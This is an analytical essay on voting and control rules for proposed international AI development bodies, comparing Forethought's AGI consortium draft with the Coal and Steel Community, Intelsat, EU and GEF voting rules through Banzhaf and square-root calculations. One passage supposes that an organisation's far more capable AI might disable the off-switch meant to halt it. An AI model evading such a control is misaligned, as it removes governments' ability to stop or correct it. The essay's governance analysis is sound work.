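The agreement could eventually lead to a project like MAGIC, because Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the ban might include a globally monitored AI development project. The two Council members would then be in a strong position to write that project's voting rules.

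### The Coal and Steel Community as a model

A plan that circulated online in 2026 combines a worldwide laboratory with much stronger powers for its member states. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites, develop AI there and supervise how members used it. To start quickly, it would make decisions in the style of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six Western European countries created in 1951.

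The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members serving six-year terms. Governments chose eight, and those eight chose the ninth. No more than two members could be nationals of the same country, and none could take instructions from any government. The Authority decided by simple majority, could issue binding orders and fines, and funded itself through a levy on coal and steel. A parliamentary Assembly could dismiss all nine members by a two-thirds vote, and companies and governments could challenge the Authority's decisions in court.

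Some of the High Authority's most important decisions also needed the assent of a Council with one minister from each country. Unless the treaty required unanimity, there were two ways to get it:

- Four of the six ministers agreed, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value.
- The ministers split three to three, the High Authority stood by its proposal after a second reading, and the three in favour included two countries that each produced at least a fifth.

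Only France and West Germany produced the required one-fifth. Together they needed one more country to give assent, while the four smaller countries needed at least one of them. Neither France nor West Germany could block a proposal alone. On the Banzhaf index, these two had about 26 per cent of the voting power each and the other four had 12 per cent each. West Germany produced more than France but had no more power, because the rule depended only on whether a country had passed the one-fifth mark.

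The Council checked the High Authority's power in practice. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the Council's ministers refused.

This rule balanced two large producers, but copying it for AI would give the United States alone a veto. With 72 per cent of recently added compute, it would be the only country to pass a one-fifth test, and no majority would be valid without it. A charter could avoid this by lowering the threshold until at least two rival states passed it, or by dropping the test.

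The 2026 plan does not specify voting weights for its council, but it adds a power that the Coal and Steel Community never had. About 30 per cent of member states could together switch off computing facilities remotely, though the author would consider a higher figure, even one above half. At 30 per cent, if all 193 UN members joined with one vote each, 58 of them could stop a project that the United States was running. If votes were weighted by compute instead, the United States could use the switch alone, while the other 192 countries, with 28 per cent of the votes between them, could not reach the threshold.

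The organisation would later give members access to compute under quotas that gave more weight to population and need. The quotas would deliberately reduce the leading state's advantage, whereas Intelsat's early members had to hope that the American lead would shrink. They would also give the leading state a strong reason not to join.

### What a single body would gain

The main argument for including everyone is that no rival would be left outside to catch up while the members slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under Forethought's plan, which would start without China, the members might therefore be able to slow down only briefly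 at a dangerous moment, unless they had a larger lead or could hold China back.

A monopoly would also change which systems developers build. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be slower to develop and less attractive commercially, at least at first. Competing companies and governments will tend to favour less safe designs, while a body with no competitors could accept the delay.

The 2026 plan points out that competition could persist even if every country had equally good AI. States might still race to automate their factories, armies and bureaucracies, and drop human oversight wherever it slowed them down. A limit on training would not prevent this. That is a reason for a worldwide body to supervise how members use AI, though it would need far more intrusive powers.

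The other argument for a worldwide body is legitimacy. Advanced AI could harm people in every country, and Hausenloy and colleagues argue that such a body would give a say to states that a technology race would otherwise sideline. Whether it would do so depends on how votes are allocated, which MAGIC does not specify. A country that joined MIRI's agreement would be safer if the ban worked, but would have no formal say over the agreement's rules.

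### Deadlock

Many specialists doubt that governments would create such a body. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded by early 2024 because AI raised too many different problems, involved too many kinds of actor and had arrived at a bad time in world politics. Many people expected a set of overlapping institutions instead. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. American reluctance to submit to UN bodies is another obstacle.

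MIRI concedes that the political will does not exist, but replies that the will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears. It suggests that the United States and China start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open secure communication channels, notify each other of major training runs and test ways to verify limits, before negotiating a binding agreement. Elsewhere MIRI argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could restrain the rest.

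This makes the plan more feasible but somewhat less legitimate. A coalition that enforces its rules on countries outside it may stop a dangerous project, but it is no longer a worldwide body where those countries have a say in its decisions.

Supporters of the Coal and Steel model can point to its speed. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and its institutions were at work by August 1952. But the Community had only six members, all neighbours, and Britain declined to join. The 2026 plan would put pressure on reluctant states by having countries such as France and Britain announce in advance how they might respond to dangerous AI projects, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. The plan describes it as uncertain whether this approach would do more good than harm. It could start the kind of conflict the organisation is supposed to prevent, and a leading state that joined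 under threat would have good reason to leave once it felt strong enough.

Cheating is also hard to detect, and a monopoly lasts only if members can catch it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* objected that monitoring large data centres would not stop developers from improving their algorithms. MIRI's draft therefore adds interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, on the assumption that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

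### Authoritarian members

A worldwide body would have to include China, and probably give it a great deal of influence. MIRI's plan would give China the same veto as the United States. Centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers could also help a government that wanted to control its own people.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to design something better, and narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse in the meantime.

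Their reply is convincing for a body that only forbids things, because a Chinese veto there can do little more than keep AI development stopped or let a safeguard lapse. In a body that built AGI, China would also have a say in what the AGI obeyed. Under Forethought's simple model of authoritarian leaders, a board that needed only American and Chinese consent to act would be no safer than an American project if China's leaders were certain to agree. But the model leaves out that the two rivals would have to agree on who would rule, which would be much harder than agreeing to stop each other.

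MAGIC's restrictions on research access are a partial answer. An authoritarian state could join the ban and receive medicines without having access to the models, but it might well refuse those terms if American scientists had access and its own did not.

### One body with too much power

If a single institution had the only advanced AI in the world, whoever captured it would face no competitor. As an alternative to one site, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, mainly to encourage a wider range of research. They acknowledge that this would make security and control harder. The network would not disperse political power if the same council controlled all the laboratories.

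Under the 2026 plan, the organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms and could halt its work through the off-switch. If the organisation fell under hostile control, states could attack its data centres, which would be in remote places so that fewer people would be hurt.

Few countries could carry out that last threat, and most of those that could already have the most influence. The off-switch is a better safeguard for small states, if each member has one vote and the switch still works when they need it. A body whose AI is far more capable than its members' might find a way to disable the switch, so governments would need to control it from outside the organisation and test it regularly.

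## What a 52 per cent stake decides in the Intelsat-style plan

Forethought would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity in its AGI consortium. The American share of the votes would probably be higher, at least at first, because some of the remaining equity would have no votes. Forethought does not publish vote counts, so those below are calculated from its figures.

### How much of the equity would vote

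The plan would allot 52 per cent of the equity to the United States, 15 per cent to the eight other founding members together, 10 per cent to countries in good standing and 23 per cent to later buyers. Shares that companies hold, or that remain unsold, would carry no votes.

It is unclear whether the 10 reserved points carry votes, but they probably do not. Although the draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity and explicitly denies them only to companies and individuals, it also lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive. Forethought would distribute half of the reserved points equally among countries and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, even India would receive only about 0.9 of a point, which is below the 1 per cent minimum for a board seat. The proposal also lacks Intelsat's provision for small holders to share a seat.

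| Who votes | Points voting | US share of votes (per cent) | Points the US needs from others to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with countries holding all 23 later points | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Founders and later members, with countries holding all 23 later points | 90 | 57.8 | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6 | 0 |

The United States has a majority in every row, so it can make ordinary decisions alone and has 100 per cent of the voting power on them. It can also veto major decisions, because the other members together never hold more than 48 points. It can pass a major decision alone in only some rows.

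The United States' 52 points are exactly two-thirds of 78, so it needs an ally to reach two-thirds only if more than 78 points carry votes. If the reserved points do not vote, countries outside the founding group would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 later points to pass that total. Giving votes to the reserved points would not be enough by itself, because it would bring the total only to 77.

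The consortium would probably start with founders as the only voters (the bottom row) and sell the later points in stages. Governments might be slow to buy them. If the paying members raised $1 trillion for their 90 points, all at the same price, 11 points would cost about $122 billion. Companies might buy points before governments do. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion, and their points would not reduce the American share of the votes.

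Absences could have the same effect as unsold equity. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of "vote share" for a major decision but does not specify whether this means all votes or only votes cast. If it means votes cast, the United States could pass a major decision alone whenever members with at least 22 of the 100 points abstained or stayed away. The draft has no quorum to prevent this, whereas Intelsat's interim committee could not meet with only its largest member present.

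### The condition missing from the draft treaty

The proposal requires the founders' agreement only in its main text, where a major decision needs "a two-thirds majority and agreement from at least ⅔ of Founding Members." The corresponding clause in the draft treaty reads, "Major decisions are made by supermajority (⅔) vote share."

Under the treaty's version, the United States could control every major decision from the first day, including the limits meant to stop the AI from being loyal to one country. It could also amend the treaty, for example by shortening the list of major decisions.

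The United States could then preserve this control by choosing who joined. Excluding a willing investor is a major decision, but that rule protects China only once the voting total exceeds 78 points. Until then, the United States could reject any country whose purchase would take the total past 78. The timing of equity sales is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently delay them by an ordinary vote. Its advantage looks temporary but could therefore last indefinitely under the rules.

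The omission was probably a mistake. MacAskill presents the draft treaty as a more detailed version of the proposal, and it is stricter in another respect, listing nine kinds of major decision where the main text names three. But the longer list does little to protect allies if one country can approve everything on it.

The case for an American majority does not support omitting the need for other founders' consent. In a footnote, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defends the balance of power on the assumption that the United States would not accept less influence, but that balance includes the consent requirement. Under the treaty's wording, allies might start with no formal influence over any of the few decisions that Forethought wants them to share.

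The draft treaty also omits two technical safeguards described in the main text. Under the first, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if technically feasible, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Equity would not affect this vote, so the United States would have one vote of nine, and six other founders could decrypt the weights without it. If the treaty added this rule but kept its voting clause, the United States could approve a model's deployment alone but would need five other founders to decrypt the weights. The second safeguard would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres, though MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this.

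### What the founders' consent is worth

The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders to reach six, so any four of the eight could block a decision. Four are Five Eyes members and four are countries from the chip supply chain, so either group could block a decision by voting together.

When the United States meets the weighted test alone, only the count of founders matters. The possible winning coalitions are:

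| Other founders who join the United States | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| Five | 56 |
| Six | 28 |
| Seven | 8 |
| All eight | 1 |
| **Total** | **93** |

The United States is critical to all 93 winning coalitions. Each of the other eight founders is critical to only 35, those in which exactly four of the remaining seven also join. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often each member is critical. The United States accounts for 93 of the 373 cases, or 24.9 per cent of the voting power, and each of the other founders has 9.4 per cent. Without the founders' condition, the 52 per cent stake would give the United States 100 per cent.

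Forethought's simple model gives the American leader a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. Under the treaty's wording, that leader alone could decide on launch day to make the project autocratic, so the risk would be 20 per cent. With the founders' condition, at least five of the other eight leaders would also need such ambitions, which would lower the risk to about 0.2 per cent.

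The condition would help countries that joined later much less. Suppose the eight founders split their 15 points equally, giving each 1.875. The United States and any five of them would then have 61.4 points, more than the 60 needed when founders and later members vote. If the reserved points carried no votes, a country could buy all 23 later points and never change the result of a major decision. Later members might sometimes matter if the founders' shares were unequal, because the five founders that agreed could be those with the smallest shares.

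Under the treaty's wording, the United States would need 8 points from other members once countries had bought all 23 points. If China or the European Union held that many, it and the United States could amend the treaty even if all eight other founders objected. Dropping the founders' condition would therefore help the United States most, but it could shift influence from the other founders to a large later member.

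### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed voting threshold prevents the largest member from deciding alone only while that member's share stays below it. The International Monetary Fund's 85 per cent threshold for amendments is far above any member's share. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* lists a second requirement, acceptance by three-fifths of the members. An amendment expanding the IMF's investment authority took effect with 113 acceptances, exactly the minimum the IMF gives, so the required number of members can be as hard to reach as the required share of votes.

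Intelsat's interim rule set the threshold at the largest member's vote plus 12.5 points, so no member could meet it alone, however large its share or however many others stayed away. In 2025, Forethought credited this rule with giving allies some influence, but in its 2026 proposal it uses a fixed two-thirds threshold without explaining the change.

If a major decision in the AGI consortium required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 per cent of all votes, the United States would need another 8.4 points when only the founders were voting. The other eight founders hold 1.875 points each, so five of them would have to agree, the same number that the founders' condition requires. If countries then bought all 23 points available for later purchase, the United States would need 11.25 points from other members, which six founders or a sufficiently large later member could supply.

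A charter would have to specify whether the 12.5 means votes or percentage points of equity. The two were the same at Intelsat because the quotas added up to about 100 however many members joined or left. They would differ in a consortium with unsold equity, where a margin of 12.5 equity points would require the support of seven of the eight other founders at launch.

Forethought observes that voting rules are often strange because they come out of particular negotiations. The founders of an AGI consortium could choose a margin to suit their own membership. If the eight shared their points equally, the four other Five Eyes members would have 11.2 per cent of the votes at launch, so a margin above that would require the consent of at least one chip-supply country.

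A moving threshold can be more lenient than a two-thirds rule when the largest member's share is small. If members cast all 100 points, the United States would need 12.5 points from other members under the Intelsat rule and 14.7 under the two-thirds rule. A charter could avoid this by requiring whichever threshold was higher.

The rule also cannot be satisfied if the largest member has more than 87.5 per cent of the votes, because the threshold then exceeds 100 per cent. Intelsat's shares could in principle have moved in that direction, because under the interim agreement published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, members could decline to pay for certain cost overruns, and others could take on the payments and receive larger quotas. The AGI consortium would reach this limit at launch if the eight other founders took up fewer than about 7.4 of their 15 points. The charter would then need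 another rule to prevent deadlock.

### Wording that would close the gap

Several small changes to the draft treaty would stop the United States from passing major decisions alone at launch, but their later effects differ. The table assumes that the eight other founders share their points equally and that the reserved points do not vote. The last column shows how many of the eight the United States would need if countries bought all 23 later points and all the buyers voted with it.

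| Rule for major decisions | Other founders needed at launch | Other founders needed later, if all later members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the votes, as drafted | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of all 100 points, whether or not they vote | 8 | 0 |
| Largest member's votes plus 12.5 per cent of all votes | 5 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of the votes, with any member's share capped at 52 per cent | 3 | 0 |
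| 85 per cent of the votes | 3 | 1 |

Only restoring the founders' condition would give the original allies the same protection in both cases. Counting all 100 points would give each of the eight a veto at launch but no guaranteed influence later.

Votes above the cap would be shared equally among the other members, as in Intelsat's permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (published by the United Nations in 1981). A 52 per cent cap would give each of the eight other founders 6 per cent of the votes at launch, up from 2.8. Intelsat's 40 per cent cap would be a much larger change, because the eight together could then pass ordinary decisions against the United States.

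Negotiators could adapt the founders' condition from a treaty already in use, BRICS's *Agreement on the New Development Bank*. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up the bank in 2014. Under the agreement, the most important decisions need the votes of four of the five founders and two-thirds of "the total voting power of the members". A comparable clause for the AGI consortium would be "A major decision requires the agreement of six founding members and of members holding two-thirds of the total voting power."

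Requiring a fixed number of founders to agree, rather than a fraction, would matter if founders left. If three left, two-thirds of the remaining six would be four, so the United States would need only three partners. A fixed requirement of six would need every remaining founder to agree. Basing the threshold on "total voting power" would also stop abstentions from lowering it. Unsold equity would still not count, because the bank's members vote only with shares they have subscribed to buy.

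The bank also bars any increase in a member's shares that would reduce the founders' combined voting power below 55 per cent or raise a later member's above 7 per cent. Under a 7 per cent limit, China could have at most 6.3 of the 90 voting points in the AGI consortium. The United States would need 8 more points for two-thirds, so the two could not pass a major decision without another member.

A charter could combine the founders' condition with the Intelsat margin. The United States would still need the support of five other founders at launch. Once later members held all 23 of their points, those five founders would supply only 9.4 of the 11.25 points required, and the United States would also need a sixth founder or some of the later members. This would give later members some voting power without allowing them to replace the original allies.

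The United States would keep its veto under every rule in the table. Intelsat's later clause would remove it by letting all but three governors pass a decision. On a board of the nine founders, six of the other eight could then overrule the United States.

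## Double majorities and square-root weights

A charter can also limit a large member without giving every state an equal vote. A double majority counts each vote twice, for instance once by state and once by population, and a proposal has to win both counts. Square-root weighting uses a single count, with each state's votes proportional to the square root of its population, so a country with 100 times the population of another has ten times as many votes.

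Some plans for an AGI consortium include double majorities. The founders' condition in Forethought's plan creates one, and the Centre for Future Generations proposes that strategic decisions require separate supermajorities of founders and of all full members. No AGI plan appears to use square-root weights.

### Counting states and people

Ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union. The Council's *Qualified majority* sets out the rule by which it adopts about 80 per cent of them. A proposal from the European Commission passes if it is supported by at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Most proposals from elsewhere need the support of 72 per cent of the states (20 of 27). An abstention counts as a vote against.

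States that together have more than 35 per cent of the population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that this minimum makes it harder for the larger states to block proposals together.

A double majority favours the largest states through the population count and the smallest through the count of states, at the expense of those in between. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, calculated each state's voting power under the EU's 2004 draft constitution, which had the same 55 and 65 per cent thresholds. Germany had 11.9 per cent of the power and Malta 1.6 per cent, both more than they would have had with square-root votes, while Poland had less, at 5.9 per cent.

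*New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives an example of how the double majority changed countries' power to block a law. Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had 58 of the 92 votes needed to block a law under the previous rules. Under the double majority, they had 64 million of the 179 million people needed.

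The four-state minimum would have a much larger effect in a small consortium. In Forethought's founding group of nine, the United States has about 45 per cent of the population, so the population requirement alone would give it a veto. With the four-state minimum, it would need three partners to block a proposal. Any six founders could pass a proposal, and population would matter only when exactly five were in favour.

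When only some EU members take part in a vote, a blocking minority instead needs the smallest number of states that together have more than 35 per cent of the participating population, plus one more. Among the nine founders, that would be the United States and any one partner. On the Banzhaf index, the United States would have about 34 per cent of the voting power under this version and 20 per cent under the four-state version, so negotiators who copied "the EU rule" would need to specify which version they meant.

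### Counting countries and money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects, counts both countries and contributions in its votes. It began as a World Bank programme and used the Bank's weighted voting system. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), governments replaced that system in 1994 because developing countries wanted more democratic decisions.

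The current rules are in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, any member may demand a formal vote. To pass, a decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of participating countries and of countries that have supplied 60 per cent of contributions. GEF's *Organization* lists 186 participants, so at least 112 must agree. A donor that had supplied more than 40 per cent of contributions could block a decision alone.

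The Council has 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. A Council member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately, so the allocation of seats affects who speaks in the Council but not how many votes each country has. An AGI consortium could keep its board small and still count every member's vote in the same way.

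*Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a 1635 dispute in a Jewish congregation in Kremsier, Moravia, over the choice of a shamash, or synagogue attendant. Forty of the 45 members voted for one candidate. The other five, a rich man with his two sons and two sons-in-law, paid 60 per cent of the community's tithes. By long custom, a candidate needed a majority both by number of members and by tithes paid. The first requirement prevented the rich family from imposing its choice on everyone else, and the second prevented the other forty from choosing an attendant whom the family would mostly pay for.

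The forty asked Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal to set the custom aside. He upheld it, but their candidate still won because part of the attendant's salary came from a fund to which members contributed per person. Once Krochmal included that fund, the candidate had a majority of the money too. How an AGI consortium measured contributions could be just as decisive. Counting only cash would favour the United States, while a generous valuation of Dutch chip-making equipment or Japanese materials would help its partners.

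Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 78 per cent of the founders' equity at launch. If GEF's rule applied, the United States would meet the funding threshold alone, and no coalition could meet it without the United States. It would also need five of the other eight founders to reach 60 per cent of the countries. The same coalitions would win under the founders' condition, but GEF's rule would apply to every decision that went to a vote, so the United States would keep its veto but lose its power to decide routine matters alone.

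The GEF counts all contributions since its pilot phase, so early donors keep the credit for what they paid. In an AGI consortium, this advantage would shrink faster. If members' spending grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Abecassis and colleagues assume for the leading training run, each year's spending would make up about 58 per cent of the total to date. A member that greatly increased its contributions could soon overtake a founder.

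O'Neill and Peleg prefer a threshold of half for both counts. They argue that negotiators would easily agree on half, because any other number invites haggling. They conclude from calculations and UN voting records that such a rule blocks only slightly more proposals than an ordinary majority. That result may not apply to a consortium in which one member supplies most of the money, since that member's vote alone would decide one of the counts.

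They also show that a common alternative, dividing some votes equally and the rest by size, can backfire. For example, a consortium might have five members whose sizes are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10, and require 51 of 100 votes to pass a proposal.

| Member's size | Votes by size alone | Votes if a quarter are divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 (three members) | 16 each | 17 each |
| 10 | 40 | 35 |

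When votes are allocated by size, the largest and smallest members together have a majority of 52. After the change, they have only 49, and the three middle members have a majority of 51 on their own, so the smallest member loses all its power despite gaining two votes. O'Neill and Peleg say this is unlikely in a large organisation, but an AGI consortium might have only nine members. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for partly weighted votes would need checking for this problem. A double majority avoids it because, by a theorem of Peleg's, also requiring a majority of members never makes power less equal than weighted voting alone.

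### Penrose's square-root law

In 1946, Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, studied how countries' votes in the UN General Assembly might be weighted to give every citizen the same influence. He assumed that each government votes as the majority of its citizens wish. A citizen then affects the international result only if they influence their government's position and that government influences the result.

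Suppose an odd number of people, *N*, vote yes or no on a national question. One person's vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If each of the others votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2 to the power *N* − 1. With three voters, the other two split evenly in two of four cases, so the chance is 50 per cent. With five voters, it is six in 16, or 37.5 per cent.

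For large *N*, a standard approximation for factorials reduces this to

√(2 / (π*N*)), or about 0.8 / √*N*.

A voter's chance of deciding the result is about one in 1,250 in a country of a million voters and a tenth of that, one in 12,500, in a country of 100 million.

A citizen changes an international decision only if their vote decides the national position and their country's vote then decides the international result. The chance of both is 0.8 / √*N* multiplied by the country's voting power. For citizens of every country to have the same chance, voting power has to rise in proportion to √*N*. The United States has about 66 times as many people as New Zealand, so an American is about an eighth as likely as a New Zealander to decide a national vote. The United States would therefore need about eight times New Zealand's voting power to give their citizens equal influence.

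*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) gives another reason for square-root weights. A government casts all its country's votes on one side, even if nearly half its citizens disagree, and in a large country those citizens can number tens of millions.

| | People (millions) | In favour (millions) | Governments vote | Square-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
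| One large state | 49 | 25 | Yes | 7 |
| Three medium states | 16 each | 4 each | No | 4 each |
| Three small states | 1 each | ⅔ each | Yes | 1 each |

Only 39 per cent of the people support the proposal, but four of the seven governments vote for it, and their countries have 52 per cent of the population. It would pass under a double majority rule with both thresholds at half. With square-root weights, it would get 10 of 22 votes and fail. The EU's threshold of 65 per cent of the population would also stop it, so the example is a stronger argument against low thresholds than against double majorities in general.

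### The Jagiellonian compromise

Giving states votes in proportion to the square root of their populations does not by itself give them voting power in that proportion, because power also depends on the passing threshold. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński 2004) proposes a threshold of 62 per cent for the 25 EU members of the time. At that level, each state's share of the voting power almost exactly equals its share of the votes.

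They later derived an approximate formula for any group of states:

threshold = ½ × (1 + √(sum of *N*) / (sum of √*N*))

The first sum is the total population, and the second adds up the square roots of the members' populations. The threshold falls as a group grows. In simulations with random populations, the best threshold averaged 66 per cent for ten members and 61.4 per cent for 26. A charter could include the formula itself, so that the threshold adjusted whenever a country joined or left.

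The press named the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given the largest EU states more power than the Treaty of Nice, then in force, but less than the double majority. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 50 scientists endorsed it in an open letter to EU governments in 2004.

Governments were less interested in square-root votes, although Poland argued for them in the treaty talks of 2007. Poland and Spain had been the main opponents of the double majority, which cut their power compared with the Treaty of Nice. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in December 2007, kept the double majority. At Poland's request, the start of the new system was postponed to November 2014, according to europa.ba, and until March 2017 any state could still ask for a vote under the old rules.

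Poland also won a way to delay decisions. States with about 19 per cent of the EU's population (55 per cent of the share needed for a blocking minority) can suspend negotiations while the Council seeks a compromise. Transport & Environment notes that a simple majority can end the suspension.

The EU had to persuade some states to accept a new rule that would reduce their existing power. O'Neill and Peleg describe a similar case from the 1990s, when France opposed a German party's proposal for a double majority because the two countries then had equal votes and Germany had more people. They conclude that it is easier to adopt a rule when founding an organisation than to change one later. An AGI consortium could choose its rule at its founding, but it would have little experience with square-root votes to draw on. The users that Słomczyński and Życzkowski list are non-governmental bodies such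 as the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement.

### Nine founders with square-root votes

The table applies the formula to the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, using UN population projections for 2026 from *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. Together the nine have about 768 million people, and the threshold is 69.1 per cent.

| Founder | People (millions) | Share of people (per cent) | Share of votes (per cent) | Share of voting power (per cent) |
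|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 45.4 | 25.7 | 24.3 |
| Japan | 122 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Germany | 84 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| South Korea | 52 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Canada | 40 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Australia | 27 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The formula assumes a large membership, but even with nine states each one's power is within about 1.5 points of its votes.

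The United States would need at least four partners to pass a decision. It could not block one alone, because that takes more than 30.9 per cent of the votes, but it could block one with any other founder except New Zealand. To overrule the United States, the other eight founders would need every vote among them except New Zealand's.

The four countries from the chip supply chain (Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands) could together block a decision. The four Five Eyes members other than the United States, with 30.6 per cent, would fall just short. Under the founders' condition, either group could block a decision.

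Measured by the Banzhaf index, the United States has nearly the same power under these square-root votes as under the founders' condition, which gives it 24.9 per cent. But the square-root rule lacks the American veto included in the founders' condition, and the American government would probably care most about whether the other members could ever overrule it.

Proposals would be about equally hard to pass under the two rules. If every coalition were equally likely, 17 per cent of them could pass a proposal with square-root votes and 18 per cent could under the founders' condition. Forethought applies its condition only to major decisions, and a consortium that needed to make routine decisions quickly would probably have to limit the square-root rule to major decisions too.

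If China joined the nine, it would have 34 per cent of the votes and the United States 17 per cent. The formula would raise the threshold to about 71 per cent, so China could block decisions alone and the United States could not. Even a two-thirds threshold would leave China with a veto. A charter could prevent this by capping each member's share, but citizens would then no longer have equal influence.

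The formula also gives countries more votes in total if they join separately. By Słomczyński and Życzkowski's figures, the 27 states they studied would have more than four times as many votes as separate members than as a single member. If the EU joined an AGI consortium, the choice between one membership and 27 would affect its total votes more than any likely change in its population.

### Whether voters are independent

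Penrose's result depends on voters deciding independently, as if each tossed a coin. In a country of 100 million such voters, the average gap between the two sides would be about 8,000 votes. Real national votes are rarely that close, because people in the same country share news sources, parties and traditions.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, tested the assumption behind square-root weights, that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. They rejected it using data from American and European elections. They found that one voter's chance of being decisive in an electorate of *N* voters is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, rather than 1/√*N*. Giving each country votes in proportion to its population would then be, in their words, "basically fair".

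In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He chooses weights that bring the council's vote as close as possible to the result of a popular vote across all the states. If a common belief, such as a shared religion or ideology, influences voters equally in large and small countries, fair weights are proportional to population. If its influence weakens as countries get larger, the fair weight can be any power of population between ½ and 1.

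The outcome of this dispute would help decide whether the United States had a veto in an AGI consortium. If the nine founders' votes were weighted by population to the power 0.75, halfway between the two positions, the United States would have 35 per cent of the votes, enough to block a decision at a threshold of either two-thirds or 69.1 per cent. It would have 45 per cent if votes were proportional to population.

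Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that voters are not fully independent. They reply that the links between voters differ from issue to issue and change over time, so nobody has a good model to replace Penrose's, and that a rule meant to last should not be based on today's patterns. This is a reasonable defence of the square root as a neutral starting point, but it does not address the finding that large countries' elections are less close than the theory predicts.

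Penrose also assumed that each government votes as most of its citizens want, which would be less realistic in an AGI consortium. Governments would rely partly on secret information to decide when to deploy a model or how to secure its weights, and most citizens would have no settled opinion on these questions. The case for square-root votes would then depend less on giving citizens equal influence and more on finding a compromise between equal votes for each country and votes in proportion to population.

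### Who pays and who can block

Square-root voting weights also don't depend on how much each member contributes. In Forethought's plan, the United States would supply 78 per cent of the founders' investment at launch. With square-root weights it would have 26 per cent of the votes, and the other founders could in principle commit American money to a project the United States opposed. Members could instead pay in proportion to their votes, but the other eight would then have to pay about three-quarters of the budget, much as they would under CERN's original cap on contributions.

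A second count based on contributions would protect the main payer, but would restore its veto if it supplied most of the money. Extra counts also make decisions harder to pass. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) examined square-root votes combined with a minimum number of states. When that minimum was high, keeping power close to Penrose's ideal required such a high threshold for the weighted vote that very few coalitions could pass anything.

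Losing the veto is probably the hardest part for the leading state to accept. With square-root votes, negotiators could restore it just by raising the threshold to 75 per cent. The United States could then block any decision alone but would still need several partners to pass one.

### Quadratic voting

Neither double majorities nor square-root weights account for how much a member cares about a decision. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, argue that majority rule fails people with unusually strong interests, because an indifferent majority can outvote them. Supermajorities and vetoes partly remedy this, but a member can use a veto over something trivial.

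Under quadratic voting, members buy votes on each issue, and the total price is the square of the number bought. One vote costs one credit, two cost four and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a member keeps buying only while the next vote is worth its price. In theory, the number of votes it buys reflects how strongly it feels about the issue.

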